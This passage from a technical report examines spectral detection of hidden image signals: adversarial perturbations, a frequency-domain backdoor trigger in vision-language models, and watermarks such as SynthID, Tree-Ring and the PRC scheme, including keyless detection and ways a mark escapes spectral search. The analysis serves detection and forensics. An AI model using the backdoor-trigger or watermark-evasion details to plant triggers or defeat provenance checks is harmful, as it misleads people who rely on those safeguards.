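If the bands in SpectralDefense are numbered as they appear to be, its results support the high-frequency account for BIM on CIFAR-10, but not for other attacks or data. The same bands gave an AUC of only 61 to 63 per cent for DeepFool, so a small perturbation can be hard to detect even at the frequencies where it is most visible.

An attacker can also choose the perturbation's spectrum. IFAP, a method from 2025, shapes its perturbation to match the spectrum of the image it alters. Suppose that the match is exact and that the perturbation adds 1 per cent to the energy at every frequency. The gradient energy and the pixel energy then both rise by 1 per cent, so their ratio T does not change. Fourier magnitudes alone cannot distinguish the altered image from the same photograph with half a per cent more contrast. A blind search also finds nothing,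 because no bin rises relative to its neighbours. Such a perturbation may still be detectable from phases, from the model's feature maps or from the model's response to small changes in the image.

Prodhan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the useful frequencies vary between vision-language models. They applied Gaussian blur, which weakens fine waves most, to Flickr8k images with the FreqDoor trigger. On LLaVA, the trigger's success rate fell from 98 to 9 per cent. On InstructBLIP it fell only from nearly 100 to 76 per cent, and on BLIP-2 to 62 per cent. JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail, affected the models more evenly, leaving success rates of 53 to 64 per cent. The models learned to respond to this backdoor trigger in training, so ordinary adversarial perturbations may behave differently. But a detector that examined only the finest waves could miss signals that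 InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 still respond to after blurring.

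## Detecting an embedded watermark with and without its key

Someone looking for adversarial noise rarely knows the pattern in advance, but someone looking for a watermark often does, because the company that adds the watermark keeps a secret key that determines its pattern. With the key, a detector can find a faint pattern that never repeats and produces no spectral peaks. Keyless detection, done without the key or the official detector, is harder, and a tester can easily mistake another trace of the image generator for the watermark.

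### Correlation with a known pattern

In a simple scheme, the key seeds a random-number generator, which produces a pattern w with the value +1 or −1 at each of the image's n pixels. The embedding program multiplies this pattern by a small amplitude a and adds it to the image. To look for the mark, the detector computes the image's residual r, multiplies it by the pattern pixel by pixel and averages the products:

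$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i r_i$$

On an unmarked image, positive and negative products largely cancel. If the residual is white noise with standard deviation σ, the score ρ has mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n. On a marked image, each w_i also multiplies its own copy in the residual, which raises the score by a because (±1)² = 1.

For a 512×512 image with a = 1 and σ = 5, the standard deviation of the score is 5/512, or about 0.01 grey levels. The mark puts the score about 100 standard deviations above zero. A threshold of 4.8 standard deviations is enough for a false-positive rate of one in a million. A blind search of the same image finds nothing, because the random pattern has no spectral peaks.

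The pattern has to line up with the image. If someone crops one column of pixels from the left edge, the correlation disappears, because neighbouring values of w are unrelated. The detector can use a Fourier transform to try all 262,144 possible shifts, but trying that many raises the threshold from 4.8 to about 6.8 standard deviations. Unknown rotations and changes of scale multiply the number of alignments to try, so many schemes need another way to realign the image.

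### Matching a message

Many watermarks carry a string of bits, which can identify a model or a user. The detector reads the bits from the image and counts how many agree with the expected message. On an unmarked image each bit agrees by chance half the time, so the probability that at least k of L bits agree is

$$P(\text{matches}\ge k)=2^{-L}\sum_{j=k}^{L}\binom{L}{j}$$

With 48 bits and a threshold of 40 matching bits, about 465 million of the 281 trillion possible strings pass. An unmarked image therefore passes about 1.7 times in a million.

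*PhaseMark* (2026) uses this formula to set separate thresholds for verification, which means checking whether an image carries one particular message, and identification, which means finding which of a million users' messages it carries. Identification compares the image with a million messages, so the permitted error rate for each one has to be a million times smaller. For 48 bits and an overall false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the thresholds are 33 matches for verification and 43 for identification. The stricter threshold misses more edited images. If editing flips each bit with a probability of 10 per cent, about 95 per cent of marked images still have at least 40 matches, but only about 65 per cent have the 43 needed for identification.

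The formula assumes that the bits match independently, which may not be true of a trained decoder on clean images. If matches always came in pairs, so that the 48 bits amounted to 24 independent ones, the chance of at least 40 matches would be about 770 in a million instead of 1.7. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, call simulated rates of this kind misleading and rely on large collections of images instead. To show this way, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1.7 in a million, a tester needs about 1.8 million clean images with no false alarms.

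### Marks in the pixels

A tiled watermark repeats one block of the key pattern across the image so that a detector can realign an image that has been resized or rotated. In a 1024×1024 image, a tile of 128×128 pixels fits 64 times, and the autocorrelation has peaks at shifts that are multiples of 128 pixels. If someone shrinks the image to 75 per cent of its size, the peaks move to multiples of 96. The detector infers the scale from this spacing, undoes the change and correlates the image with the key pattern. If someone rotates the image, the detector infers the angle from the tilt of the peaks.

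People without the key can find the same peaks. With an amplitude of 1 and noise of standard deviation 5, the autocorrelation at a shift of one tile is about 40 times its random variation. A blind search of the spectrum also works, because the tile concentrates its energy on 16,384 of the spectrum's 1,048,576 points. A random tile's coefficients vary in strength, so about 55 peaks pass the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Designers of tiled marks accept that others can find the mark in return for a detector that tolerates resizing.

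Learned schemes don't start from a fixed pattern. One network, the encoder f, changes the image, and another, the decoder g, decides whether the change is present. Gowal and colleagues describe the training of SynthID-Image, Google's watermark for generated pictures, with this objective:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

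Here x is an image, τ is a random edit such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The distance d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Training therefore rewards marks that survive editing, as long as people are unlikely to see them.

This objective doesn't require a grid or any particular spectrum. The mark f(x) − x can also change with the image, in which case a correlation detector has no single pattern to use. An encoder with strided layers may still produce a grid, for the same structural reason that gradients from such networks can contain checkerboards.

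Other learned schemes build the mark into the image generator. A latent diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers, the starting latent, removes noise from it in many steps and then uses a decoder network to turn the result into pixels. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (*The Stable Signature*, 2023) fine-tuned the decoder so that every picture it produces contains a fixed binary signature. They report that their extractor recognised pictures cropped to 10 per cent of the original content with more than 90 per cent accuracy, at a false-positive rate below one in a million.

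Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, trained the watermarking networks on latents instead of pixels, then trained either the generator or its decoder to reproduce the mark. Marking latents was up to 20 times as fast as marking pixels. When the mark is built into the generator, no unmarked version of a picture ever exists, so an outsider has no original to subtract from the marked picture.

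### Marks in the starting noise

Tree-Ring, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts its watermark in the Fourier spectrum of the starting latent, not the spectrum of the finished image. The program transforms the latent, writes concentric rings around the centre of its spectrum and transforms it back. The generator then runs as usual. In the settings that *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) lists, the rings fill a disk with a radius of 14 bins in one channel of the latent, which covers 613 coefficients, or about 15 per cent of a 64×64 channel.

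The generator turns the latent noise into objects and surfaces through dozens of nonlinear steps, so a wave in the latent affects which shapes appear and where, rather than adding a wave of the same frequency to the pixels. A tester who examines the spectrum of a Tree-Ring picture therefore has no reason to expect rings. Even if the generator merely enlarged the latent, the rings would appear within 14 bins of the centre of the picture's spectrum, where photographs are strongest.

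The official detector first recovers the starting latent by running the diffusion process backwards, a procedure called inversion, and then compares the recovered coefficients with the key. Inversion is approximate, partly because the detector doesn't have the text prompt that produced the picture. It also requires a suitable diffusion model and much more computation than a correlation.

The false-positive rate of Tree-Ring is estimated from measurements. *PGID* (2026) notes that the original paper gives no threshold and sets one from 5,000 unmarked generated pictures. That sample is large enough to set a threshold for a rate of 1 per cent, at which 50 of the pictures would be wrongly flagged, but too small for a rate of one in a million.

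Part of a Tree-Ring mark can disappear before generation begins. A spectrum corresponds to an array of real numbers only if the coefficients at (l, k) and (−l, −k) have equal magnitudes and opposite phases. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that early schemes often broke this symmetry, so the software had to discard the imaginary part of the result, which damaged the mark and made the noise less like what the model expects. The paper's own scheme, HSTR, keeps the symmetry. On the same set of edited images, HSTR scored 0.993 for verification and 0.946 for identification, while Tree-Ring scored 0.699 and 0.125.

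Gaussian Shading also marks the starting latent, but through the signs of its entries. In the version that *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* tests, the latent has 4×64×64 = 16,384 entries and the message has 256 bits, so each bit controls the signs of 64 entries. The detector can then recover a bit even if inversion gets many of those signs wrong.

### What Google has published about SynthID-Image

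SynthID-Image adds its watermark to finished images. Gowal and colleagues chose this design because it works with any generator, which lets Google use one detector for the output of many models. By the time of their 2025 paper, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The system's developers treat detecting the watermark and reading its message as separate problems, and they calibrate the detection threshold after training to a chosen false-positive rate.

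Much of the testing checked whether people could see the watermark. Team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, and the target was for their accuracy in picking the marked one to be within 10 percentage points of chance. External raters saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. Gowal and colleagues paid particular attention to logos, sparse drawings and nearly uniform pictures, because watermarks in such images are hard to hide or fragile. They note that leaving some content unmarked can improve the system's overall performance.

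The published benchmarks cover SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, not the version in Google's own products. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, SynthID-O had the best reported visual quality and robustness of the methods compared. At that rate, a service that received a million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 1,000. The paper describes open release as a possibility that the design allows, so outsiders still lack the production encoder they would need to study the mark directly.

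Access to official detection has become much wider since then. People can check a file in Gemini, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Voss (2026) reports in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that a separate SynthID Detector opened worldwide on 7 October 2026 and covers only media from Google and its partners. OpenAI's own checking tool is inconclusive when it finds neither a watermark nor signed metadata. People can remove some watermarks and forge others, so a missing mark doesn't prove that an image is not AI-generated, and a detected mark doesn't conclusively prove where the image came from.

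### Keyless detection from many images

A mark that is the same in every image is easy to find without the key, even if it looks like random noise. Averaging the residuals of M images leaves the mark at full strength but reduces the noise, which varies between images, by a factor of √M. If the mark has an amplitude of 1 grey level and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, averaging 200 images reduces the noise to 0.35 grey levels, and most of the pattern is visible in the average.

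Detecting that some common pattern exists takes far fewer images and needs no grid. A tester can multiply the residuals of two images pixel by pixel and average the products. For unrelated 512×512 images, this average has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 25/512, or about 0.05. A shared mark of amplitude 1 raises it by 1, which is 20 standard deviations. If the amplitude is only a quarter of a grey level, the rise is 1.3 standard deviations with two images, but about 13 if the tester multiplies the average residuals of two separate sets of ten images.

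Phase coherence makes the same comparison one frequency at a time. For M images with Fourier coefficients F_j(l, k), it is

$$C(l,k)=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{F_j(l,k)}{|F_j(l,k)|}\right|$$

Each image contributes an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of its phase. If the phases are random, the arrows mostly cancel and the typical coherence is 1/√M. If a shared pattern dominates that frequency, the arrows line up and the coherence approaches 1. Dividing by the magnitude prevents a few images with strong texture from dominating the result.

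With enough images, coherence can reveal a wave too weak for a blind search to find in any one of them. A constant wave with about 5.5 times the background power gives a coherence of 0.95, whereas a peak in a single image of 1536×2816 pixels must have about 19 times the background power to pass the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

The images must have the same size and alignment, because cropping changes the phases. High coherence means only that the images share a pattern. JPEG blocks start at the top left corner of every file, and a generator may leave a pattern at fixed positions in every picture, so either can produce coherent phases without a watermark.

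Gaussian Shading puts its watermark in the starting noise. Its basic form uses the same signs in every starting latent, which is less obvious than repeating a pixel pattern. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, found that marked images made from the same prompt resemble each other more than unmarked ones do, and that people can easily see the difference. Each marked image on its own still has the same distribution as an unmarked one, so the repetition shows only in a collection. Using a new key for each image prevents this, but the detector then needs a way to find the right key.

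A tester who trains a classifier doesn't have to guess what the marked images have in common. Gunn and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on marked and unmarked images, and it quickly learned to recognise every watermark they tested except their own. The unmarked images must come from the same generator as the marked ones. A classifier trained on one company's marked images and camera photographs may learn to recognise the generator instead of the watermark, and its accuracy would look just as good.

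### Watermarks that resist keyless detection

A watermark is cryptographically undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell watermarked images from unwatermarked ones, even after examining many images of its choosing. This is a stronger requirement than being distortion-free, which means leaving the distribution of a single image unchanged. Gunn and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme example, in which a model fixes its random numbers in advance and so returns the same output whenever it receives the same prompt. A single output would look normal, but anyone who submitted the prompt twice would notice the repetition.

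Gunn and colleagues' scheme, the PRC watermark, relies on a pseudorandom code, a set of strings that look random to everyone without the key. To make a picture, the program draws a string c of +1s and −1s from the code and an array y of ordinary Gaussian noise. It then sets each entry of the starting latent to

$$\tilde z_i=c_i\,|y_i|$$

The code sets only the signs of the numbers, and their sizes are those of normal noise. Each picture gets a new string, so averaging many pictures doesn't produce a common pattern.

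The key is a list of parity checks. Each check names a small number, t, of positions in the string, and the code makes the product of the signs at those positions predictable. In an unmarked picture, about half the checks hold by chance. If inversion recovers 90 per cent of a marked picture's signs correctly and the other errors are negligible, about 76 per cent of the checks hold when t is 3, and 60 per cent when t is 7. With thousands of checks, both shares are easy to distinguish from one half. Gunn and colleagues also prove that the false-positive rate does not exceed a limit the operator chooses when creating the key.

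The proof of undetectability is short. Suppose that an efficient program A could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Someone could then take a string, use it for the signs of a starting latent, run the generator and give the picture to A. The answer would reveal whether the string came from the code or was random, which contradicts the assumption that the code is pseudorandom. Formally, for a latent with n entries and any constant c,

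$$\left|\Pr[A=1\mid\text{marked}]-\Pr[A=1\mid\text{unmarked}]\right|\le O(n^{-c})$$

Because A can be any efficient program, the result covers spectral tests, averaging, phase coherence and trained classifiers together.

The code's pseudorandomness is an assumption that rests on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, as *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) explains. In this problem, the solver receives many equations in unknown bits, some with wrong answers, and has to distinguish them from random equations. Researchers believe this is hard when the problem is large enough, but nobody has proved it.

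The theorem also describes what happens as n grows, but a real latent has a fixed size. With 16,384 signs, there are about 7×10¹¹ sets of three positions. Someone who could recover the signs from many pictures could test every set for a product that is too predictable. With seven positions there are about 6×10²⁵ sets, far too many to try. A larger t therefore hides the mark better, but it makes the official detector less tolerant of errors. Gunn and colleagues didn't strictly use the parameters their proof requires, and they warn against using their implementation where undetectability is critical.

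In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection practical parameters give. One of their methods recovers parts of the secret checks in fewer than 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) steps for every image setting they examined. Another exploits a flaw in key generation that can make two positions in the string always agree, apart from noise. Both methods need a public key that lets anyone add the mark but not detect it, so they don't directly apply if the company keeps all its keys secret. Wang and colleagues propose corrections and think that practical image schemes may still be possible, with weaker guarantees.

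Gunn and colleagues point out that watermarks added to a finished picture can't have the same guarantee without further assumptions, because anyone with the original can see that the two files differ. SynthID-Image adds its watermark this way. Outsiders don't normally have the original, however, so the argument doesn't mean that they can detect the mark in practice.

A watermark can be embedded without changing any pixel values. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, generate several candidate pictures for a prompt and use a secret function of their content to choose which one to return. The chosen picture is an ordinary output, so its pixels contain no added pattern for a spectral test to find. However, a single picture gives only weak evidence of the watermark. With N candidates, the detection rate can be at most N times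 the false-positive rate, so 32 candidates allow at most 32 per cent detection at 1 per cent false positives. Combining several pictures from the same source strengthens the evidence. With 32 candidates, the AUC rose from 0.920 for one picture to 1.000 for ten.

### The reverse-SynthID claim

In April 2026 a developer with the username Aloshdenny published reverse-SynthID, a project that the developer says can find Google's watermark without the official detector. According to Weatherbed's *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, the developer generated 200 pure black or white pictures with Gemini, averaged them and recorded the magnitude and phase at every frequency in each colour channel. The developer calls the strongest consistent frequencies carriers, and claims a detection accuracy of 90 per cent and a phase coherence above 95 per cent.

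Google told The Verge that the tool can't systematically remove SynthID watermarks, but did not address the detection claim. The developer also acknowledged being unable to remove the mark completely. Weatherbed didn't test the tool, so her report is not independent evidence that it works or that it fails.

An accuracy of 90 per cent does not determine the false-positive rate. If half the test images were clean, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. The source of the clean images matters even more. If they were ordinary photographs, a detector could achieve the same accuracy by picking up any regular trace in Gemini's output, not just the watermark.

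The nonzero pixels in the averaged black pictures may not all be watermark, contrary to the developer's view. A generator asked for black need not produce exact zeros, and its small errors may repeat across pictures. Black pictures also distort any mark they contain. Pixel values can't go below zero, so a wave loses its lower half, which halves its amplitude and adds a false component at twice the frequency. On white pictures the wave loses its upper half instead, and the false component changes sign, so comparing the two sets would help to expose it. A learned encoder may also mark a black picture differently from a photograph.

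The coherence figure is stronger evidence of a real signal. The project's collection has 88 images, and random phases across that many images give a typical coherence of 1/√88, or about 0.11. Even if the project picked the highest values from some 2.2 million distinct frequencies, chance would rarely produce one above 0.5. If the published values are correct, the images share a signal at these frequencies.

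The project lists four carriers for images of 1536×2816 pixels, and all four lie at multiples of 1/16 cycle per pixel in both directions (multiples of 96 bins along the shorter side and 176 along the longer one). Only 256 of the spectrum's 4,325,376 points, or about 1 in 17,000, meet this condition, so four points chosen at random would all meet it about once in 8×10¹⁶ attempts. The carriers almost certainly come from something that repeats every 16 pixels.

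A watermark encoder that processes the image in blocks of 16 pixels would put its energy at exactly these frequencies, and so would an image generator whose last layers build the picture in such blocks. Both patterns would start at the top left corner of every picture and so have the same phase in each. Some file formats also work in units of 16 pixels, including JPEG when it stores colour at half resolution. The carriers' coherence and positions fit all three explanations equally well, so they can't show that SynthID produced the carriers.

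Unmarked images from the same generator, in the same size and file format, would show whether the watermark causes the coherence at the four frequencies. The test needs few images because those frequencies are already known. With 20 unmarked images, random phases would push at least one of the four above a coherence of about 0.55 only 1 per cent of the time. If the coherence stayed near 0.95, the generator or the file format would be responsible. If it fell to the level of chance, the watermark would be the likely source. A value in between would suggest that both contribute.

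Outsiders can't easily obtain this control from Gemini, because Google marks all its generated images. It has to come from Google, which could generate a few dozen pictures with the encoder switched off. OpenAI's pictures may offer a substitute. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding SynthID to images on 19 May 2026. If the generator and output format stayed the same across that date, pictures from before and after it would form a natural comparison. The result would apply only to OpenAI's generator and the variant of SynthID it uses.

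## Where the regular-grid assumption fails

A search for spectral peaks works best when the hidden pattern is the same everywhere in the image. Stated exactly, the assumption is that the residual r at position x is

$$r(x)=h(x)+e(x),\qquad h(x+u)=h(x)\ \text{and}\ h(x+v)=h(x)\ \text{for every } x$$

where h is the hidden pattern, e is everything else, and u and v are two fixed steps, such as 8 pixels to the right and 8 pixels down. Because the steps are the same everywhere, the pattern has one spacing and one orientation. It also has constant phase, meaning that it never shifts partway across the image, and it never fades. In practice its strength only has to be similar throughout. Anyone who blames the peaks on a hidden signal also assumes that e has no peaks at the same frequencies.

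If the pattern is less regular than the search assumes, the search may miss it. If e has peaks of its own, a harmless image can trigger an alarm. Unless another size is given, the examples below use the 512×512 image from the blind search. In that image, a ripple with an amplitude of 1 grey level in noise of standard deviation 5 has a peak 2,600 times the mean noise power, and the threshold is 16.4 times the mean.

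### Resizing and rotation

A grid with a period of 8 pixels completes 128 cycles across an image 1024 pixels wide. If software shrinks the image to 224 pixels, the frequency becomes 128/224, or 0.571 cycles per pixel. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the wave folds to 1 − 0.571 = 0.429 unless the software filters it out first. The folded wave is at bin 96, and the grid's harmonics fold to bins 32 and 64. These are all multiples of 32, so someone who saw only the small image would infer a period of 224/32 = 7 pixels. That corresponds to 32 pixels in the original, four times the true period.

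The resizer determines how much of the ripple remains. With an amplitude of 1 and noise of 5, the peak in the 1024-pixel original is about 10,500 times the mean noise power. Nearest-neighbour scaling reduces this to about 500 times. Area scaling halves the ripple's amplitude but reduces the noise much more, so the peak is about 3,000 times the mean noise power. Both peaks are far above the threshold of 14.7 for a 224-pixel image, but a filter with a sharper cut-off would weaken the ripple further.

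The best remedy is to search the original file. If only the downsized version exists and the grid's original frequency bin is known, its new bin is the distance from the original bin to the nearest multiple of the new width.

Scaling ratios that aren't whole numbers make the spacing uneven. If a system shrinks images from 1000 to 224 pixels, an attacker alters pixels that are sometimes 4 and sometimes 5 pixels apart, with an average gap of 4.46. If the alterations are equally strong, the first peak stays at bin 224 with 92 per cent of the magnitude it would have with even spacing. The second, at bin 448, keeps about 70 per cent. The remaining energy goes into weaker peaks at other multiples of 8 bins. A program that allows only whole-number periods would check bins 250 and 200 and miss the main peak.

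Autocorrelation is even more misleading here. It reaches about 54 per cent of its maximum at a shift of 4 pixels, 46 per cent at 5 and 93 per cent at 9, so the clearest short period is 9 pixels, twice the true period of 4.5. The distance between peaks in the spectrum gives a better estimate of the spacing.

Rotating an image rotates its spectrum by the same angle. If an image is rotated by 5 degrees, a peak at bin 64 on the horizontal axis moves 5.6 bins off the axis. A blind search still finds the peak, but a test at fixed positions may not. If the test searches only within 5 bins of a predicted position 224 bins from the centre, a 1.3-degree rotation moves the peak out of range. Missing the peak hardly matters for image-scaling attacks, because the rotation also moves the altered pixels away from those the resizer reads. It matters more for watermarks, because their detectors often have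 to work on rotated copies.

Resizing, rotation and shear all turn one lattice of peaks into another, so a program that fits two step vectors of any length and direction can still recognise it. The patent *Method for the estimation and recovering of general affine transform* uses such peaks to estimate how a watermarked image was transformed. According to the patent, false peaks from compression do little harm because the grid supplies so many real ones.

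### Perspective, lenses and printing

Perspective and lens distortion change a pattern's spacing across the image, so no single lattice fits the whole image. Suppose a camera photographs vertical stripes at an angle, and the 512-pixel photograph has a horizontal frequency of about 61 cycles per image width at the top and 67 at the bottom. The stripes fan out, so their direction changes as well as their spacing. Their peak in the Fourier spectrum spreads over about 40 bins, and its highest point falls from 2,600 times the mean noise power to about 70 times.

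A strong grid is still detectable under this distortion, but one with a quarter of the amplitude would not be. Transforming smaller blocks separately helps, because the spacing changes less within each block. In blocks of 256×256 pixels, the peak is about 330 times the mean. In blocks of 128×128 pixels, it is sharper still but only about 160 times the mean, because each block contains fewer pixels. When the strength of the distortion is unknown, a search should therefore try more than one block size.

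Distortion affects harmonics more than the first peak. In this example, the fourth harmonic spreads four times as far in each direction as the first peak. The peaks nearest the centre are therefore the most likely to survive, although the photograph's own content is also strongest there.

Printing and scanning can add several distortions at once. The page may lie at an angle, the paper may move unevenly through the machine, and blur weakens the highest frequencies. In *Multibit Digital Watermarking Robust Against Local Nonlinear Geometrical Distortions*, Voloshynovskyy, Deguillaume and Pun (2001) designed a watermark for images with local distortion. They repeat the mark in small blocks and describe the distortion as a set of local transformations, each combining shifting, stretching, rotation and shear. The detector estimates these transformations together, with a penalty for implausible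 combinations. They report high robustness on Stirmark, a standard collection of attacks on watermarks. A blind search can use the same idea by letting the fitted lattice change gradually from block to block.

### Uneven strength and shifts in phase

Watermarking software often makes a mark stronger in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice it. This uneven strength spreads some of the mark's energy from each spectral peak into neighbouring bins. Suppose half the image is smooth, with noise of standard deviation 2 and a periodic mark of amplitude 0.4, and the other half is textured, with noise of standard deviation 10 and a mark of amplitude 2. About 31 per cent of the mark's energy moves into neighbouring bins, and the peak is 1,800 times the mean noise power. Dividing the residual by its local standard deviation before the transform evens out the mark's amplitude and raises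 the peak to 2,600 times the mean noise power.

A sudden phase shift can be worse. If someone joins two marked images so that the ripple in the right half is half a period out of step with the left, the two contributions cancel exactly at the original bin. The energy moves to either side, and the two neighbouring bins each have about 1,000 times the mean noise power. A blind search finds these peaks easily, but a test that reads only the predicted bin misses them, which is another reason to include the surrounding bins.

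### Patterns that cover part of the image

A grid is harder to detect when it covers only a small part of the image. If it covers a fraction c, its contribution to the Fourier coefficient falls to c times the original and its power to c², while the noise still comes from the whole image. At 5 per cent coverage, the power ratio falls from 2,600 to about 6.6, well below the threshold of 16.4. This is partly why small triggers in image-scaling attacks are hard to detect.

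When the mark covers 5 per cent of the image, a transform of the marked area alone excludes the other 95 per cent of the noise. The power ratio is then about 131, and it is proportional to the coverage c instead of c². In this example, a whole-image search fails when coverage drops below about 8 per cent, but a transform of exactly the marked area works down to about 0.7 per cent, which is a square roughly 40 pixels wide.

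The position of the marked area is usually unknown, so the search has to try many blocks. If the marked 5 per cent is a square 114 pixels wide and the search uses 128×128 blocks that overlap by half, the best block gives a power ratio between about 38 and 105, depending on where the square falls. Searching 49 blocks with 8,192 distinct bins each raises the threshold from 16.4 to 17.5. Even the lowest ratio exceeds this threshold, so the grid is detectable wherever the square falls.

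### Random placement

Some hidden signals have no regular spacing to detect. The earlier pattern brightened the same pixel in every 8×8 tile by 4 grey levels, in noise of standard deviation 2, and produced peaks 16 times as high as the background. If a secret key instead chooses a random pixel in each tile, the pixels' contributions at each frequency have random phases and typically add up to only a quarter of the background. The average power rises by about 6 per cent, and no peak appears.

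Someone with the key can still find the dots by correlation, with a score about 128 standard deviations above zero. Changing the block size or fitting a more flexible lattice does not help a blind search. A tester without the key needs either other evidence or many images that share the same pattern.

Small random shifts in the positions of a grid's dots weaken its frequency peaks without removing them. If each dot moves at random by −1, 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and vertically, the first horizontal peak of an 8-pixel grid keeps about 80 per cent of its magnitude, the second a third, and the third only 14 per cent. A search confined to the highest frequencies could miss such a grid even though its lowest-frequency peaks are still strong.

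The randomness can also be in the spectrum. Some watermarks include a template, a set of extra peaks at random positions in the middle frequencies. The template helps the detector undo rotation and resizing. A blind search can find these peaks individually, but a test that requires a lattice would reject them.

### Compression, cameras and editing software

Harmless processing can leave periodic patterns with peaks as sharp and regular as those of a hidden signal. Many of these patterns have periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 128 pixels, because file formats and software tend to use powers of two. A grid with one of these periods is weaker evidence of a hidden signal than a grid with a period of, say, 11 pixels, unless someone has resized the image.

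JPEG's blocks have a period of 8 pixels, and colour stored at half resolution can add a period of 16. A file's header shows whether it is a JPEG now, but not whether a PNG was converted from one. Lu and colleagues found that JPEG's peaks are nearly equal in height in the spectra they used, but one bright pixel per 8×8 tile would also produce equal peaks, so peak height isn't conclusive either. A better control is to save clean images of the same kind as JPEGs at the same quality and measure the height of their peaks. The quality matters because strong compression makes the blocks more prominent. *FAIR (2026)*, which proposes a training method for detectors of AI-generated images, attributes the method's failure to help one of the detectors to severe blocking at quality 50.

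Some devices also leave "dimples", a slight bias that repeats in every 8×8 block because of how they round numbers during compression. Averaging all the blocks reveals the bias, and subtracting the average removes it. But the subtraction would also remove a hidden grid with the same period, so it can't distinguish the two.

Most digital cameras record only one colour at each pixel, in a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels. This interpolation can leave traces of resampling in an unedited photograph. Gallagher and Chen, in *Image Authentication by Detecting Traces of Demosaicing*, use these traces as evidence that a picture came from a camera and not from computer graphics. They report high reliability even on JPEG photographs. Like other resampling traces, this one appears only in the spectrum of the residual's absolute values, which distinguishes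 it from a grid of consistently lighter dots. Other unedited photographs from the same camera can serve as a further control for comparison.

Earlier resizing leaves a pattern whose period depends on the scaling factor. For example, enlarging an image by a factor of 1.3 leaves a period of about 4.3 pixels. If someone then saves the image as a JPEG, the spectrum also contains mixed peaks at the resizing frequency plus multiples of one eighth of a cycle per pixel. If a single scaling factor explains all the peaks, resizing is a more likely cause than a perturbation or watermark.

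A photographer can resize an image without editing it by using digital zoom, which enlarges part of the picture inside the camera. Gallagher (2005) considered this case in *Detection of linear and cubic interpolation in JPEG compressed images*. Lu and colleagues found that the peaks almost disappear when the scaling factor is below 1, so shrinking is less likely to cause a false alarm.

### A harmless pattern that looked like a watermark

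Adobe's photo software adds a pattern that repeats every 128 pixels. Researchers found it because it had begun to make camera attribution match photographs to the wrong cameras. Camera attribution uses the faint, fixed noise of a camera's sensor to identify which camera took a photograph.

Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, examined seven sets of photographs from one camera model, the Leica Q2. Five sets produced false matches, and the metadata of all five mentioned Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop. The autocorrelation of a residual showed clear peaks on a 128×128 grid. The pattern also appeared when Butora and Bas exported a uniform picture from the same software, so it could not have come from a camera sensor.

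The software adds the pattern separately to each colour channel, just before it converts 16-bit values to 8-bit ones. The pattern is absent from 16-bit TIFF files and from 8-bit PNG files exported directly from Photoshop. It was identical for two users and had been in use since at least 2014. Adobe told Butora and Bas that the pattern is for dithering, which means adding slight variation so that smooth areas such as skies don't show bands after the conversion.

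In the spectrum, this dither looks just like a watermark that repeats a 128×128 tile. An Adobe tag in the metadata suggests dither, but many services strip metadata. A stronger check is to export a plain picture from the same software, average its 128×128 tiles and compare the result with the average tile of the suspect image. The export settings should match, because the pattern differed considerably between JPEG quality levels. It also differed by about 10 per cent between computers.

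Butora and Bas also removed the pattern by estimating it from the average tile, then subtracting from each tile only as much of the average as that tile contained. This prevented the false matches for the Leica. The subtraction would also weaken a real watermark with the same period, so a detector should identify the pattern before removing it.

### Print, screens and textures

Printed pictures consist of small halftone dots. A pattern of 150 lines per inch has a period of 4 pixels in a scan at 600 pixels per inch, and 2 pixels at 300. Scanning the page again at another resolution can distinguish these dots from a grid added to the scanned file, because the dots' period in pixels changes in proportion to the resolution, while the added grid would not be in the new scan. This test can't rule out a watermark on the printed page, because its period would change too. In colour prints, the dots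 of each ink are usually set at a different angle, which provides another clue.

A photograph of a screen contains the screen's own pixel grid, with a period equal to the number of camera pixels per screen pixel. Garcia and de Queiroz photographed a laptop with a phone from three distances and estimated this number from the width of the displayed faces. It was 3.08 at 20 centimetres, 1.93 at 30 and 1.40 at 40. The grid therefore appears with a period of about 3.1 pixels at 20 centimetres. At 40 centimetres, its frequency is 1/1.40 = 0.71 cycles per pixel, which is above the sampling limit of 0.5, so it appears as a coarser pattern with a period of 3.5 pixels.

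This folding may help explain why their detector was reliable only at ratios above 2. At lower ratios, the grid's frequency is above the limit, and camera blur weakens the grid pattern before it folds. If the screen is still available, photographing it from another distance should move the peaks. If only the file remains, peaks that appear inside the visible screen but not outside it suggest that the screen is the source.

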